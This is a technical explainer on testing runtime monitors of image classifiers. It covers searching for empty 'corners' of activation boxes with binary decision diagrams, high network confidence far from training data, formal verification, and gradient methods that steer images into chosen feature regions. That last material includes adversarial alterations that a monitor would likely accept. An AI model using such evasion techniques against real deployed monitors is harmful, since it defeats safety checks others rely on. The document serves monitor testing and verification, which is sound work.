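In the example with five vectors, $(0.8,2.8)$ has the code 011011, which is 2 bits from the high–high corner, 111111. The closest training codes to the low–low corner, 000000, are 3 bits away. Here Hamming distance ranks the two empty corners in the same order as ordinary distance does.

### Calculating with whole sets of strings

Checking every corner one at a time is feasible only for small layers. At a million corners per second, a box in a 40-neuron layer would take about 13 days, and one in an 84-neuron layer would take about 600 billion years.

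A BDD makes it possible to work with all the corners at once. It checks the bits of a string in a fixed order, following one branch for 0 and another for 1, until it reaches "in the set" or "not in the set". When two branches continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation only once.

The set of all corners is an example of how much space this can save. With 2 bits per neuron, a string represents a corner if the two bits of every neuron are equal. For each neuron, the diagram needs one node for the first bit and two for the second, one for each value of the first bit. For 40 neurons, 120 nodes represent all 1.1 trillion corners.

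The algorithm has five steps:

1. For each training image, compute the string and add it to a set, $S_{\text{train}}$.
2. Build the set of all corners, $S_{\text{all}}$. For each neuron, this means taking the strings whose bits for that neuron are all 0 or all 1, and then keeping only the strings that meet this condition for every neuron.
3. Subtract to get the unsupported corners, $S_{\text{unsup}}=S_{\text{all}}\setminus S_{\text{train}}$.
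4. Enlarge $S_{\text{train}}$ until it contains every string within Hamming distance $\Delta$ of a training string. Call the result $S_{\text{train}}^{\le\Delta}$.
5. Subtract again and return $S_{\text{unsup}}\setminus S_{\text{train}}^{\le\Delta}$.

The fourth step uses existential quantification, the formal name for ignoring one bit at a time. The 2018 monitor of Cheng and colleagues used the same operation to widen its set of stored patterns. Each round ignores each bit separately and combines the results, which extends the distance by 1.

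At the start of each round, the algorithm copies the current set, then applies every quantification to that copy. Without the copy, the changes would accumulate from one bit to the next, and a single round would add every possible string.

The enlarged set also contains strings, such as 010, that do not represent any position on the grid. They do not affect the answer, because the last step only removes strings from a set of corners, but they can make the diagram larger.

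Every corner that the algorithm returns differs from every training string in at least $\Delta+1$ bits. The enlarged set still contains the original training strings, so the second subtraction alone would give the same result. The first subtraction is useful because it gives the tester the complete set of unsupported corners. To rank the corners, the tester can raise $\Delta$ until none are left, and the last to disappear are the farthest from the training data.

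### A worked example

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with one box, two neurons and 3 bits per neuron. The four corners have the strings 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. Training vectors lie in the low–low and high–high corners, so the first subtraction leaves 000111 and 111000. The table shows what happens to each corner when $\Delta=1$.

| Corner | First neuron | Second neuron | Closest training string | Distance | Result |
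|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000000 | low | low | 000000 | 0 | supported |
| 111111 | high | high | 111111 | 0 | supported |
| 111000 | high | low | 011000 | 1 | dropped |
| 000111 | low | high | 011111 | 2 | kept |

Flipping at most one bit of the training string 011000 gives seven strings: 011000 itself, 111000, 001000, 010000, 011100, 011010 and 011001. Since 111000 is among them, the second subtraction removes the high–low corner. The low–high corner, 000111, remains because the closest training string is 011111, whose first neuron is two steps higher. Raising $\Delta$ to 2 would remove this corner too.

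### Corners that lie inside another box

If the monitor has several boxes, a corner of one box may lie well inside another. Cheng and colleagues consider such a corner not worth testing, because the other box already covers it. They call their solution lazy because it checks for this only after the algorithm has proposed a corner.

The check first finds the outermost point $v$ of the corner. For each neuron, $v_j=a_j$ if the corner is on the low side and $v_j=b_j$ if it is on the high side. The tester then discards the corner if some other box, with bounds $[a'_j,b'_j]$, satisfies

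$$a'_j+\delta_j < v_j < b'_j-\delta_j \quad\text{for every neuron } j.$$

For example, suppose the boxes are $[0,2]\times[0,2]$ and $[1,4]\times[1,4]$, with a margin of 0.15. The outermost point of the first box's high–high corner is $(2,2)$. Both coordinates lie between 1.15 and 3.85, so the tester discards the corner. If the second box started at 1.9 instead of 1, the coordinates would have to exceed 2.05 for the tester to discard the corner, so it would keep the corner even though the boxes overlap there.

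Checking each corner takes time proportional to $k\cdot d$. With 1,000 boxes and 40 neurons, that is at most 40,000 range checks per corner, which a computer can do almost instantly.

This check can discard corners that are worth testing, because a corner deep inside another box may still be far from every training vector. In a layer with many neurons, most of that other box is likely to be empty too.

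It can also keep corners that have training data nearby. The encoding has no code for values outside the box being examined, so each run of the algorithm can use only the training vectors inside that box. A vector just outside the box may be right next to a corner but not count towards that corner's Hamming distance. A tester could avoid both problems by measuring the ordinary distance from each proposed corner to all the training vectors.

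Some monitors, like that of Henzinger and colleagues, check a point only against the boxes of the predicted class. If the upper layers assign a corner of a class 3 box to class 8, such a monitor will reject it unless it also lies in a class 8 box. The tester therefore has to run the upper layers on a point from the corner before counting it as part of the accepted region.

### Nearly every corner passes the filter

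Filtering out the corners that have support barely narrows the search. The paper doesn't give the counts, but they follow from its definitions. If a single box surrounds the feature vectors of 60,000 handwritten digits in a 40-neuron layer, it has $2^{40}$ corners, or about 1.1 trillion. If each margin covers less than half of its neuron's range, the corners do not overlap, so each vector lies in at most one corner. At most one corner in 18 million can therefore have support, the same share as for the half-range cells counted earlier.

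A tester who chooses each neuron's low or high margin by coin toss will therefore almost certainly arrive at an unsupported corner. Since these corners are so easy to find, the main task is to choose among them.

In their experiment on digits, Cheng and colleagues examined corners more than 3 bits away from the training data. Their table of settings gives neither $\phi$ nor $\delta$, but the effect of this threshold is easy to calculate for $\phi=2$, the smallest value the method allows. A neuron in the middle range is one step from both margins. A neuron in a margin is zero steps from that margin and two from the opposite one. The number of corners within distance 3 of a training vector depends only on how many of its 40 neurons are in the middle range:

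| Neurons in the middle range | Corners within distance 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1+40=41$ |
| 1 | $2\times(1+39)=80$ |
| 2 | $4$ |
| 3 | $8$ |
| 4 or more | $0$ |

In the second row, the neuron in the middle range can move to either margin in one step. That leaves two steps, enough to move at most one of the other 39 neurons to its opposite margin.

One training vector can rule out at most 80 corners, so 60,000 vectors can rule out at most 4.8 million, or 0.0004% of the total. With $\phi=3$, one vector can rule out at most 41 corners, because moving a neuron from one margin to the other takes three steps. A finer grid therefore needs a higher threshold to rule out as many corners.

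A threshold of 3 is low compared with typical distances. With $\phi=2$, the distance from a training vector to a corner, averaged over all the corners, is exactly 40. By the same kind of count as before, even a threshold of 12 would remove at most 25% of the corners. The threshold of 3 excludes corners very close to a training vector, but it does little to identify those where the network has to extrapolate furthest. A tester would have to raise $\Delta$ much further to find them.

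### Is Hamming distance the right ranking?

Cheng and colleagues note that Hamming distance can be translated into ordinary distance. The definitions give a lower limit. If a training vector is $s_j$ steps from a corner on neuron $j$, the gap between them on that neuron is at least $(s_j-1)w_j$ when $s_j\ge1$, and the distance is at least

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j:\,s_j\ge1}\big((s_j-1)\,w_j\big)^2}.$$

Subtracting 1 matters because two values on either side of a boundary can be almost equal, so a single step doesn't guarantee any gap between them.

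This can distort the ranking when the grid is coarse. Suppose $\phi=2$ and every neuron of a training vector is just above its lower margin. All 40 neurons then have the code 01, so the vector is 40 bits from the corner where every neuron is low and 40 bits from the corner where every neuron is high, even though it lies just outside the first and across the box from the second. A finer grid with $\phi=10$ would separate the two corners, at distances of 40 and 360, but the strings would have 400 bits, well beyond the practical limit of about 200 for BDDs.

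Hamming distance also treats all neurons alike, so a step on a neuron that barely affects the prediction counts as much as a step on one that could change it. Cheng and colleagues (2018) selected neurons for their monitor by their effect on the score for a class, and a tester could weight neurons by the same measure. The BDD operations would then have to change, because each round of enlargement gives every bit the same weight.

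Another option is to define closeness by how much small changes to an image can change each neuron's value. In his 2020 paper, Cheng calculates a range certain to contain each neuron's value after any change to the training input up to a chosen size. If the range crosses a boundary, the monitor stores the codes on both sides. In a test on a model race track, this reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected about as many unusual scenes.

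Applied to corners, this approach would replace the enlargement by Hamming distance with the set of codes that small changes to a training image might reach. No such change could produce a corner outside that set. However, the set could also include corners that small changes cannot reach, because the calculation treats each neuron's range separately and errs on the side of making it too wide.

For future work, Cheng and colleagues suggest ranking corners by estimated probability instead of Hamming distance. The two rankings could differ a great deal, because the farthest corners, where the network extrapolates most, may also be the least likely to occur. A tester who wants to prevent failures in use needs to consider both how often inputs fall in a corner and how often the network is wrong there.

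The probability of an unsupported corner is hard to estimate because no training vector lies in one, so counting gives zero for every such corner. Treating the neurons as independent would give misleading estimates. Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together, and each is in its lower margin for 10% of training images and in its upper margin for another 10%. A model that assumes independence would predict that the first neuron is in its upper margin while the second is in its lower margin for 1% of images, or 600 out of 60,000, when the true number is zero.

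A normal distribution with a covariance matrix, as in the Mahalanobis monitor, would account for such pairs. But Sun and colleagues found that their network's feature vectors were not normally distributed, and a fitted distribution tends to be least accurate far from the data, where the unsupported corners are.

### Most of the empty space is not in the corners

The corners also make up very little of the box. If each margin covers 5% of a neuron's range, one corner fills $0.05^{40}$ of the volume. All $2^{40}$ corners together fill

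$$(2\times0.05)^{40}=10^{-40}.$$

This calculation is also not in the paper. It is consistent with the earlier observation that the empty space in a box lies mostly towards its corners, because "corner" has a much stricter meaning here. A point is in a corner only if all 40 neurons are in a margin, and a point picked at random from the box has on average only four in a margin. For the corners to fill half of the box, each margin would have to cover 49.1% of the range.

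A search limited to corners therefore misses nearly all of the empty space that the monitor accepts. With $\phi=2$, the grid has $3^{40}$ cells, or about 12 quintillion, and only one in 11 million is a corner. The 60,000 training vectors can occupy at most 60,000 of the remaining cells, so nearly all of those are empty too.

The algorithm could search these cells if the tester changed only the second step, building the set of all valid codes instead of the set of all corners. With 2 bits per neuron, the valid codes are all strings in which no neuron has the code 10. Most of the cells the algorithm returned would have some neurons at an extreme and others at moderate values, which seems more likely for a real image than 40 extremes at once.

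Volume is an imperfect guide to where inputs will land, though. The 40-neuron layer in the 2018 digit classifier ended with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the monitor reads the values after this step, the lower bound is zero for every neuron that was inactive on at least one training image. Many feature vectors then have several neurons exactly at their lower bounds, so the lower margins contain far more of the data than their 5% share of the range would suggest. Corners with many low neurons and a few high ones may therefore be much easier to reach than their volume suggests.

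### Wider layers

The BDD is the part of the method most likely to fail as layers grow. Its size depends heavily on the order in which it reads the bits. For the set of all corners of 40 neurons with 2 bits each, the diagram needs only three nodes per neuron if it reads each neuron's two bits together. If it reads all the first bits and then all the second bits, it has to store 40 first bits before it can compare any of them with its second bit, which takes more than a trillion nodes.

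Cheng and colleagues number the bits so that those of each neuron are adjacent, which avoids this problem for the set of corners. The order of the neurons still affects the size of the training set's diagram. Finding the best order is NP-complete, according to the tutorial, so software uses rules of thumb to find a good one.

The evidence on how large a layer BDDs can handle is mixed. The 2018 pattern monitor, which uses one bit per neuron, ran out of memory at 84 neurons when Henzinger and colleagues tried it on a laptop with 8 GB. The 2022 method needs at least two bits per neuron, so a layer of 84 needs at least 168. Yet Cheng and colleagues list a traffic-sign classifier with 84 monitored neurons among their experiments.

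A diagram of the training strings alone should fit in memory. It needs at most about one node per bit of each string, or 6.6 million nodes for 39,209 traffic signs at 168 bits each. The diagram's size after enlargement is harder to predict. A 168-bit string has about 790,000 strings within distance 3, so the enlarged set could contain up to 31 billion strings. How compactly the diagram can represent them depends on how regular the set is. Differences in available memory, bit order or the amount of enlargement could explain why one team ran out of memory and the other did not.

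If 200 bits is the practical limit, the method can handle up to 100 neurons with 2 bits each, or 66 with 3 bits. Many image classifiers have 512 or 2,048 values in the layer before the output, far beyond that limit.

Monitoring only some of the neurons reduces the number of bits. The 2018 experiment on stop signs monitored a quarter of an 84-neuron layer, so a corner would fix only 21 values. The upper layers compute a prediction from all 84 values, so the tester would have to choose the other 63 in another way, such as copying them from a training image.

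For wide layers, it may be simpler to skip the BDD. Nearly every corner is unsupported, so a tester can generate corners at random and compare each one directly with the training strings. Testing 1,000 corners against 60,000 strings of 80 bits takes about 5 billion bit comparisons, which a modern computer can do in seconds.

Random generation cannot fully replace the BDD. If the BDD fits in memory, we can use it to count exactly how many corners lie beyond a given distance, or to prove that there are none. We can also use it to find the farthest corners, which a random search would probably miss. Finding the string farthest from a given set is NP-hard in general, so neither approach is likely to find the farthest corners quickly for every wide layer.

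For each network, Cheng and colleagues selected 1,000 unsupported corners and passed 10 random points from each through the upper layers. In the 40-neuron layer, that is only about one corner in 1.1 billion, so it matters how the corners are selected. If the software lists them in order, the first 1,000 may agree on 30 of the 40 neurons, because the other 10 already provide 1,024 combinations. With a BDD, the software can instead count the corners beyond each branch and pick branches at random in proportion to those counts, which gives every unsupported corner the same chance of selection.

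## How does the network behave in the empty corners?

The upper layers turn every feature vector into a prediction, even one from a corner that no training image reached. The 2022 experiments monitored the penultimate layer, so only a linear formula and softmax came after it. A linear formula takes its most extreme values within a box at the corners, so they are a natural place to look for high confidence.

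### How confidence arises without data

The score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the neuron values plus a constant, $z_c = w_c\cdot v+\beta_c$. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, and each gap is linear too:

$$z_c - z_{c'} = (w_c-w_{c'})\cdot v + (\beta_c-\beta_{c'}).$$

Each neuron contributes to this gap independently, so we can make the gap as wide as possible inside a box by setting each neuron to its upper bound if its weight is larger for $c$ than for $c'$, and to its lower bound otherwise. The result is the outermost point of a corner. With 40 neurons, it takes 40 comparisons to find the widest gap between two classes among all 1.1 trillion corners.

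Training widens the gaps between the correct class and the others at the training vectors, but does not limit them elsewhere. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each ranging from 0 to 4, and the last layer computes three scores:

$$z_A = 2v_1,\qquad z_B = 2v_2,\qquad z_C = 2v_1+2v_2-3.$$

| Feature vector | Training data nearby? | Scores for A, B, C | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
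| (4, 0) | yes, class A | 8, 0, 5 | A | 95.2% |
| (0, 4) | yes, class B | 0, 8, 5 | B | 95.2% |
| (2.5, 2.5) | yes, class C | 5, 5, 7 | C | 78.7% |
| (4, 4) | no | 8, 8, 13 | C | 98.7% |
| (0, 0) | no | 0, 0, −3 | A or B | 48.8% |

Class C leads A by $2v_2-3$ points and B by $2v_1-3$. Both leads are 2 points at C's training vector and 5 points in the high–high corner, where the network is more confident than at any of the three training vectors. The low–low corner is just as empty, but the network does not clearly favor A or B there, so a lack of data does not produce high confidence by itself.

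With more neurons, wide gaps become common. Suppose there are two classes and 40 neurons, the gap is zero at the centre of the box, and moving any neuron from its lower to its upper bound changes the gap by 2 points. At the outermost point of a corner, the gap is a sum of 40 terms, each $+1$ or $-1$. Confidence exceeds 95% when the gap is wider than 2.94 points, which happens in 64% of the corners and at about 42% of points picked at random from the whole box.

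Real layers have unequal weights and usually more classes. With three or more classes, widening the predicted class's gap over one class can narrow its gap over another, so the network may not be most confident at a corner of the box. If the upper layers include a ReLU, even the gap between two classes can be widest inside the box.

### What happens far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such confidence is almost unavoidable if one goes far enough. Their theorem covers networks built from linear layers and ReLU steps, including convolutional ones. For almost any input $x$ and any $\epsilon>0$, there is a factor $\alpha>0$ and a class $k$ such that

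$$\frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{z_r(\alpha x)}}\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon.$$

The proof works because a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear within each. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it. As we multiply $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, the point moves along a straight line, so it crosses only finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region. In that region, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(u_k\cdot x)+c_k$. One class almost always has a steeper slope than the others, so its lead grows linearly with $\alpha$ and its probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights $u_k$ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

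Dividing the scores by a constant before softmax, which helped to filter clothing out of a digit classifier, does not prevent this, because a larger $\alpha$ produces the same result. A radial basis function network behaves differently. Each training example adds to its scores by an amount that shrinks rapidly with distance, and Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives every class nearly the same probability far from the training data.

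The upper layers often form a small ReLU network that takes the feature vector as input, so the theorem applies to them too. This matters for monitors that accept an unbounded region. For example, the nearest-neighbour monitor of Sun and colleagues ignores the length of a feature vector, so it accepts points at any distance along a familiar direction, including points where confidence is arbitrarily close to 1.

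Because the box is bounded and the theorem puts no upper limit on the factor $\alpha$, the high-confidence inputs may lie outside the box. In the example above, confidence along the diagonal reaches 99.9% only at about $(5.3,5.3)$, which the monitor rejects. A network with small enough weights could have low confidence throughout the box and still reach nearly 100% far outside it.

Experiments by Hein and colleagues on images show both possibilities. They multiplied each random noise image by the smallest factor that made a network 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. Many pixels then exceeded the maximum brightness of 1, so they projected the images back into the permitted range. The digit classifier was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of its images, and the house-number classifier on 99.9%. At a factor of 28,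 this projection sets about 96% of the pixels to exactly 1, which puts the image close to a corner of the box of permitted images.

They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. The theorem applies to these networks too, but the digit classifier needed a median factor of $3\times10^{15}$, and none of its projected images exceeded 95% confidence. For the house-number classifier, half of the projected images still exceeded 95%. Confidence inside a bounded region therefore depends on the network, so a tester has to measure it.

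### Ten thousand points from the corners

In their 2022 experiment, Cheng and colleagues measured the network's behavior in these corners in feature space, using the 10 random points from each of 1,000 unsupported corners mentioned earlier. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) with 40 monitored neurons and a classifier of German traffic signs (GTSRB) with 84.

Cheng and colleagues report confidence only for the digit classifier, in a histogram of the number of points in each confidence interval. The empty corners they tested were more than 3 bits from all training data in Hamming distance. The network gave high confidence to points from many of these corners, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that it needed further training. They do not state an average or the share of points above a threshold. For the traffic signs, they give only the settings.

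The result fits the linear mechanism, but the experiment did not compare the empty corners with supported corners, the middle of the box or empty cells outside the corners. In the 40-neuron illustration, 42% of all points in the box had confidence above 95%, so high confidence in the corners may partly reflect how the network behaves throughout the box.

Taking 10 points per corner also adds little information. If the margin in the two-neuron example is 0.2, confidence in the high–high corner varies only between 98.0% and 98.7%. In the 40-neuron illustration with margins of 5%, the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points within a corner and 6.3 points between corners. Taking one point from each of 10,000 corners would require the same computing and cover ten times as many corners.

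A more basic limitation is that a point sampled in feature space has no true label, because there is no image for a person to look at. The experiment therefore shows that the network is confident without supporting data, but not that its prediction is wrong. In the two-neuron example, a real image at $(4,4)$ might be an unusually clear instance of class C, which would justify the 98.7% confidence, or it might be something the network has never seen.

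### Checking every point in the box

Formal verification proves a claim about every point in a region instead of testing samples. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) designed such a method for a network developed by Audi that computes a self-driving car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. As mentioned earlier, they put a single box around all the training data to make such proofs possible.

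Let $[m_i,M_i]$ be the box's range for neuron $i$, and let $S_{\text{risk}}$ be a set of unsafe outputs. In the form given in the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, the question is:

$$\exists\, v\in[m_1,M_1]\times\dots\times[m_d,M_d]\ \text{ such that }\ g^L(\dots g^{l+1}(v))\in S_{\text{risk}}\,?$$

If no such $v$ exists, every input that the monitor accepts leads to a safe output. This includes inputs whose feature vectors fall in empty corners, because the proof covers the whole box.

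The method is called assume-guarantee verification. The proof assumes that the feature vector lies in the box, and the monitor checks this assumption for each input at run time. A warning means that the proof does not cover that input.

This question is much easier to answer than the same question about the whole network. A standard method, mixed-integer linear programming, represents each ReLU neuron with linear constraints and a yes-or-no variable for whether the neuron is active. In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations to examine. A camera network can have millions of neurons, but only a few come after the monitored layer. If that layer is the penultimate one, there may be no yes-or-no variables.

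Starting from the feature vector also removes the need to describe the set of realistic images. Cheng and colleagues report that a proof starting from all possible pixel values always fails on images that experts reject as unrealistic, such as ones without texture.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools perform. One set of problems used two small text classifiers, each with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. The inputs were embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces for a sentence. For each of 1,080 boxes of inputs, the tools had to decide whether a classifier gave the correct class everywhere in the box. Each box was the smallest that contained the embeddings of reworded versions of one sentence. The two leading tools settled every case within the 20-second limit,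 proving the classifier correct in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. Another set of problems tested small changes to single images, and the tools had to analyse whole image classifiers with 3,072 inputs. The best tool settled 80% of these cases in up to 100 seconds each. Its developers had proposed this set of problems and left out the easiest ones.

### Which outputs are unsafe?

The formula requires a description of unsafe outputs, but whether an output is wrong also depends on the scene. Steering left, for example, is unsafe only if the road does not bend left. In the 2019 study, Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a second small network, $h$, that reads the same feature vector and recognises a property of the scene, such as "the road bends strongly to the right". The question is then whether any $v$ in the box satisfies $h(v)=1$ and also produces an unsafe output.

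With this method they proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, as long as the monitor raises no warning. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead there, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. The data came from one stretch of a German motorway, with variations in weather and lane.

If $h$ fails to recognise a right-hand bend in an image, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues write $\gamma$ for the probability that an image has the property but $h$ misses it, and weaken the guarantee to one that holds with probability $1-\gamma$. For some properties, $h$ did not work. It detected vehicles in adjacent lanes little better than chance, probably because layers near the output discard information that the network does not need for its task.

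A plain box was often too coarse for a proof, so some monitors also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each pair of adjacent neurons. For 40 neurons, this adds 78 bounds to the original 80. The extra bounds exclude corners where one neuron is low and the next is high, if the two never differed that much in training. They would not exclude the high–high corner in the two-neuron example, because the difference there is zero, as it is for the training vector of class C.

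### What samples, proofs and counterexamples are worth

Samples can show that confident points exist and estimate how common they are. If a tester draws 1,000 corners at random, the estimated share of confident corners will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true share. Samples are much weaker evidence that no confident points exist. If all 1,000 corners gave low confidence, up to 0.3% of all corners could still give high confidence, at 95% certainty. With 40 neurons, that is up to 3.3 billion corners.

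Random points can also miss nearby inputs on which the network is highly confident. Hein and colleagues' ordinary digit classifier had an average confidence of 46% on noise images. When they let an optimiser change each pixel by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence, the average rose to 100%.

For a single corner, an exact answer is often within reach. If only a linear layer and softmax follow the monitored layer, class $c$ has a probability of at least $t$ when

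$$\sum_{c'\neq c} e^{\,z_{c'}-z_c}\ \le\ \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

The left side is a convex function of the feature vector, so standard software can minimize it over the corner. The minimum gives the highest probability of class $c$ there. For a digit classifier, ten such calculations could replace the ten samples. The same calculation for the whole box would be pointless, because the box contains ordinary training images, which the network should classify with high confidence. A proof over the whole box needs a property that familiar inputs must also satisfy, such as the steering property.

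The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produced it. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check.

A counterexample shows that the upper layers would produce an unsafe output if they received a certain feature vector, but not that any input produces that vector. The sentence classifiers have the same problem. *NLP Verification (2024)* points out that the function that turns sentences into embeddings cannot be inverted, so people cannot easily tell which sentences a region of the embedding space contains. The 662 counterexamples in the competition are points in that space, and some may not correspond to any sentence.

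A counterexample that no input can reach does not show a failure of the deployed system. A proof does not have this problem, because a statement that holds for the whole box also holds for the part that inputs can reach; unreachable points only make the proof harder to obtain.

A counterexample can help a developer improve the monitor even if no image can reach it. In the two-neuron example, the two values add up to at most 5 in the three training vectors, but to 8 in the high–high corner. If the monitor also rejects any vector whose sum exceeds 5, the highest confidence in class C anywhere in the accepted region falls from 98.7% to 78.7%. This rule will cause more false alarms if ordinary images of class C have larger sums than those in the training data.

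## Can real inputs reach the empty corners?

A point in an empty corner becomes a test case only if some input produces it. The layers before the monitored one determine which feature vectors can occur, and they may rule out some corners altogether. Suppose two monitored neurons both respond to a single property $s$ of the image, such as its brightness:

$$v_1=\max(0,s),\qquad v_2=\max(0,1-s).$$

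If $s$ ranges from 0 to 1 in the training images, the box is $[0,1]\times[0,1]$. With a margin of 0.15, the first neuron is in its upper margin only when $s$ is at least 0.85, and the second neuron is then at most 0.15. The two neurons are therefore never both high, and for the same reason never both low. This leaves two of the four corners empty, and no image can fill them.

Many other corners may be reachable, because an image usually has far more pixels than the monitored layer has neurons (784 pixels and 40 neurons for the digit classifier). But an image that reaches a corner may look nothing like a digit, and even if it is recognisable, the deployed system might never receive it.

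### Building an image from parts

Cheng and colleagues first tried to assemble an image from patches. If each neuron had one patch that produced its lowest value and another that produced its highest, a tester could reach any corner by pasting the right patches together.

They looked for the patches with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a neuron's value back to the pixels. In its basic form, the method divides the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron among the neurons of the layer before it, in proportion to what each contributed:

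$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of neuron $i$ in the earlier layer and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to neuron $j$. Repeating this step down to the input gives every pixel a share, and a heat map can show these shares.

For each neuron they examined, Cheng and colleagues compared heat maps for the five images that gave it the highest values and the five that gave it the lowest. On signs for a 20 km/h speed limit, the areas behind the highest and lowest values overlapped considerably, so they could not tell which piece of a sign to paste. They show heat maps for only four neurons, two from each network, and judged them by eye. But even if the areas did not overlap, an image would have too little room for the patches, since 40 neurons would have fewer than 20 pixels each in an image of a digit. A patch that produces a high value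 in one image may also not do so in another, because the value depends on the surrounding pixels too.

### Changing an image by gradient descent

Their other method starts with a training image $x$ of class $y$ and adjusts its pixels. If $p_c$ is a point in the target corner, the method minimises

$$\text{loss}(x)=\lVert f^l(x)-p_c\rVert_2-\lambda\cdot\text{CE}\big(f^L(x),y\big).$$

The first term is the distance from the image's feature vector to the corner point. CE is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. The cross-entropy grows as that probability falls, so subtracting it favours wrong predictions. The number $\lambda\ge0$ sets the balance between the two terms. The network's weights stay fixed while the Adam optimiser repeatedly changes the pixels to lower the loss.

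In one of their examples, the network correctly classified a handwritten "1". After the changes, the image's feature vector fell in the chosen corner and the network predicted "4". If people still read the image as a "1", the monitor missed a failure. Cheng and colleagues do not report a success rate or human ratings, and they mention practical problems in producing natural-looking images. They also found it difficult to reach a specific corner when the margin $\delta$ was small.

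The loss itself may explain part of this difficulty. Suppose $p_c$ is the centre of the corner, so every neuron must come within $\delta/2$ of its target. A feature vector that is off by $0.6\delta$ on one neuron and exact on the other 39 has a distance of only $0.6\delta$, but it lies outside the corner. One that is off by $0.4\delta$ on all 40 neurons lies inside, at a distance of $2.5\delta$. The distance term favours the vector that misses. A tester could instead measure how far each neuron value $v_j$ lies outside the corner's range $[\alpha_j,\beta_j]$:

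$$\sum_j \max(0,\ \alpha_j-v_j,\ v_j-\beta_j).$$

This sum is zero everywhere inside the corner, so the optimiser does not have to aim for any particular point.

The cross-entropy term can also pull the image away from the corner, because it has no upper limit. With $\lambda=1$, lowering $p_y$ from 1% to 0.01% reduces the loss by 4.6, as much as moving 4.6 units closer to $p_c$. The term may not be necessary, because the prediction usually changes little within a small corner. A tester can first run the upper layers on $p_c$ to see which class the network predicts there, then start from an image of a different class. If the network confidently predicts "4" in that corner, it will predict "4" for a "1" that reaches it.

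### Matching the features of another image

Gradient descent can work very well when the target is the feature vector of a real image. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image $x_s$ and an unrelated guide image $x_g$, and looked for a slightly altered source whose features match the guide's:

$$\min_x\ \lVert f^l(x)-f^l(x_g)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x-x_s\rVert_\infty<\epsilon.$$

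The constraint limits how much any single pixel value can change. The limit, $\epsilon$, is usually 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that is hard to notice.

Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of source and guide images and altered each source to bring its activations in a layer of 4,096 neurons close to the guide's. The network, trained on ImageNet photographs, never gave an altered image the class of its source, and in 95 cases it predicted the class of the guide. On average, the distance to the guide's feature vector fell to 12% of its original value. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space. Sabour and colleagues also compared the altered images' features with those of natural images near the guide, and found that the altered images did not stand out.

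A monitor that reads only this layer would therefore probably accept many of these images, and a search of empty corners would not find them.

An empty corner is a harder target because no known image has a feature vector there. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar gradient method that accepts any feature vector as its target, not just one taken from an image. The tester can therefore choose a corner as the target, but the method does not guarantee that any image's feature vector will reach it.

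Reaching a corner may be harder with digits. When Sabour and colleagues tried their method on a small digit classifier, it worked for some images, but others needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. They suggest that the depth of the network or the type of image may be responsible. Gradient descent may therefore fail to move a digit into a corner that other images can reach, because of the network or the limit on pixel changes.

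### What altered images show about natural ones

An altered image whose features fall in a corner proves that the corner is reachable, but it is much weaker evidence that natural images will fall there. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports an experiment in which researchers optimised one of two random images until its features nearly matched the other's. The optimised image looked almost unchanged and did not visibly resemble the other. Two images can therefore have nearly the same features without having anything in common that a person would recognise.

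Sabour and colleagues found the same effect in a network with random weights. With one type of random weights, the distance to the guide in the 4,096-neuron layer fell to 12%, just as in the trained network. Images may therefore be easy to move around feature space because of the network's architecture rather than what it learned about images.

Ordinary camera noise is also unlikely to have the same effect as a chosen alteration of the same size. If a neuron is connected directly to $n$ pixel values by weights of equal size, changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the neuron's value moves it about $\sqrt n$ times as far as changes of $\epsilon$ in random directions typically would. This ratio is 393 for the ImageNet network, which has 154,587 input values, and 28 for a digit with 784 pixels. These ratios are only a rough guide for deeper layers, which are not linear.

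For a system that may face deliberate attacks, a deliberately altered input is a realistic test. If random variation is the main concern, it is more informative to run recordings from the system's own camera through the network and check whether any images fall in an empty corner. This check requires no labels. If none of a million independent images falls in an empty corner, the true rate is below 3 per million with 95% confidence. Any that do are natural test cases, which a person can then label.

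### What a proof of unreachability would take

When gradient descent fails to reach a corner, the corner may still be reachable by a route that the optimiser did not find. Cheng and colleagues note that only formal verification can settle the matter. For a corner $c$ and a set $X$ of permitted images, the question is:

$$\exists\,x\in X\ \text{ such that }\ f^l(x)\in c\,?$$

Unlike the proofs about the upper layers, this one has to cover every layer up to the monitored one.

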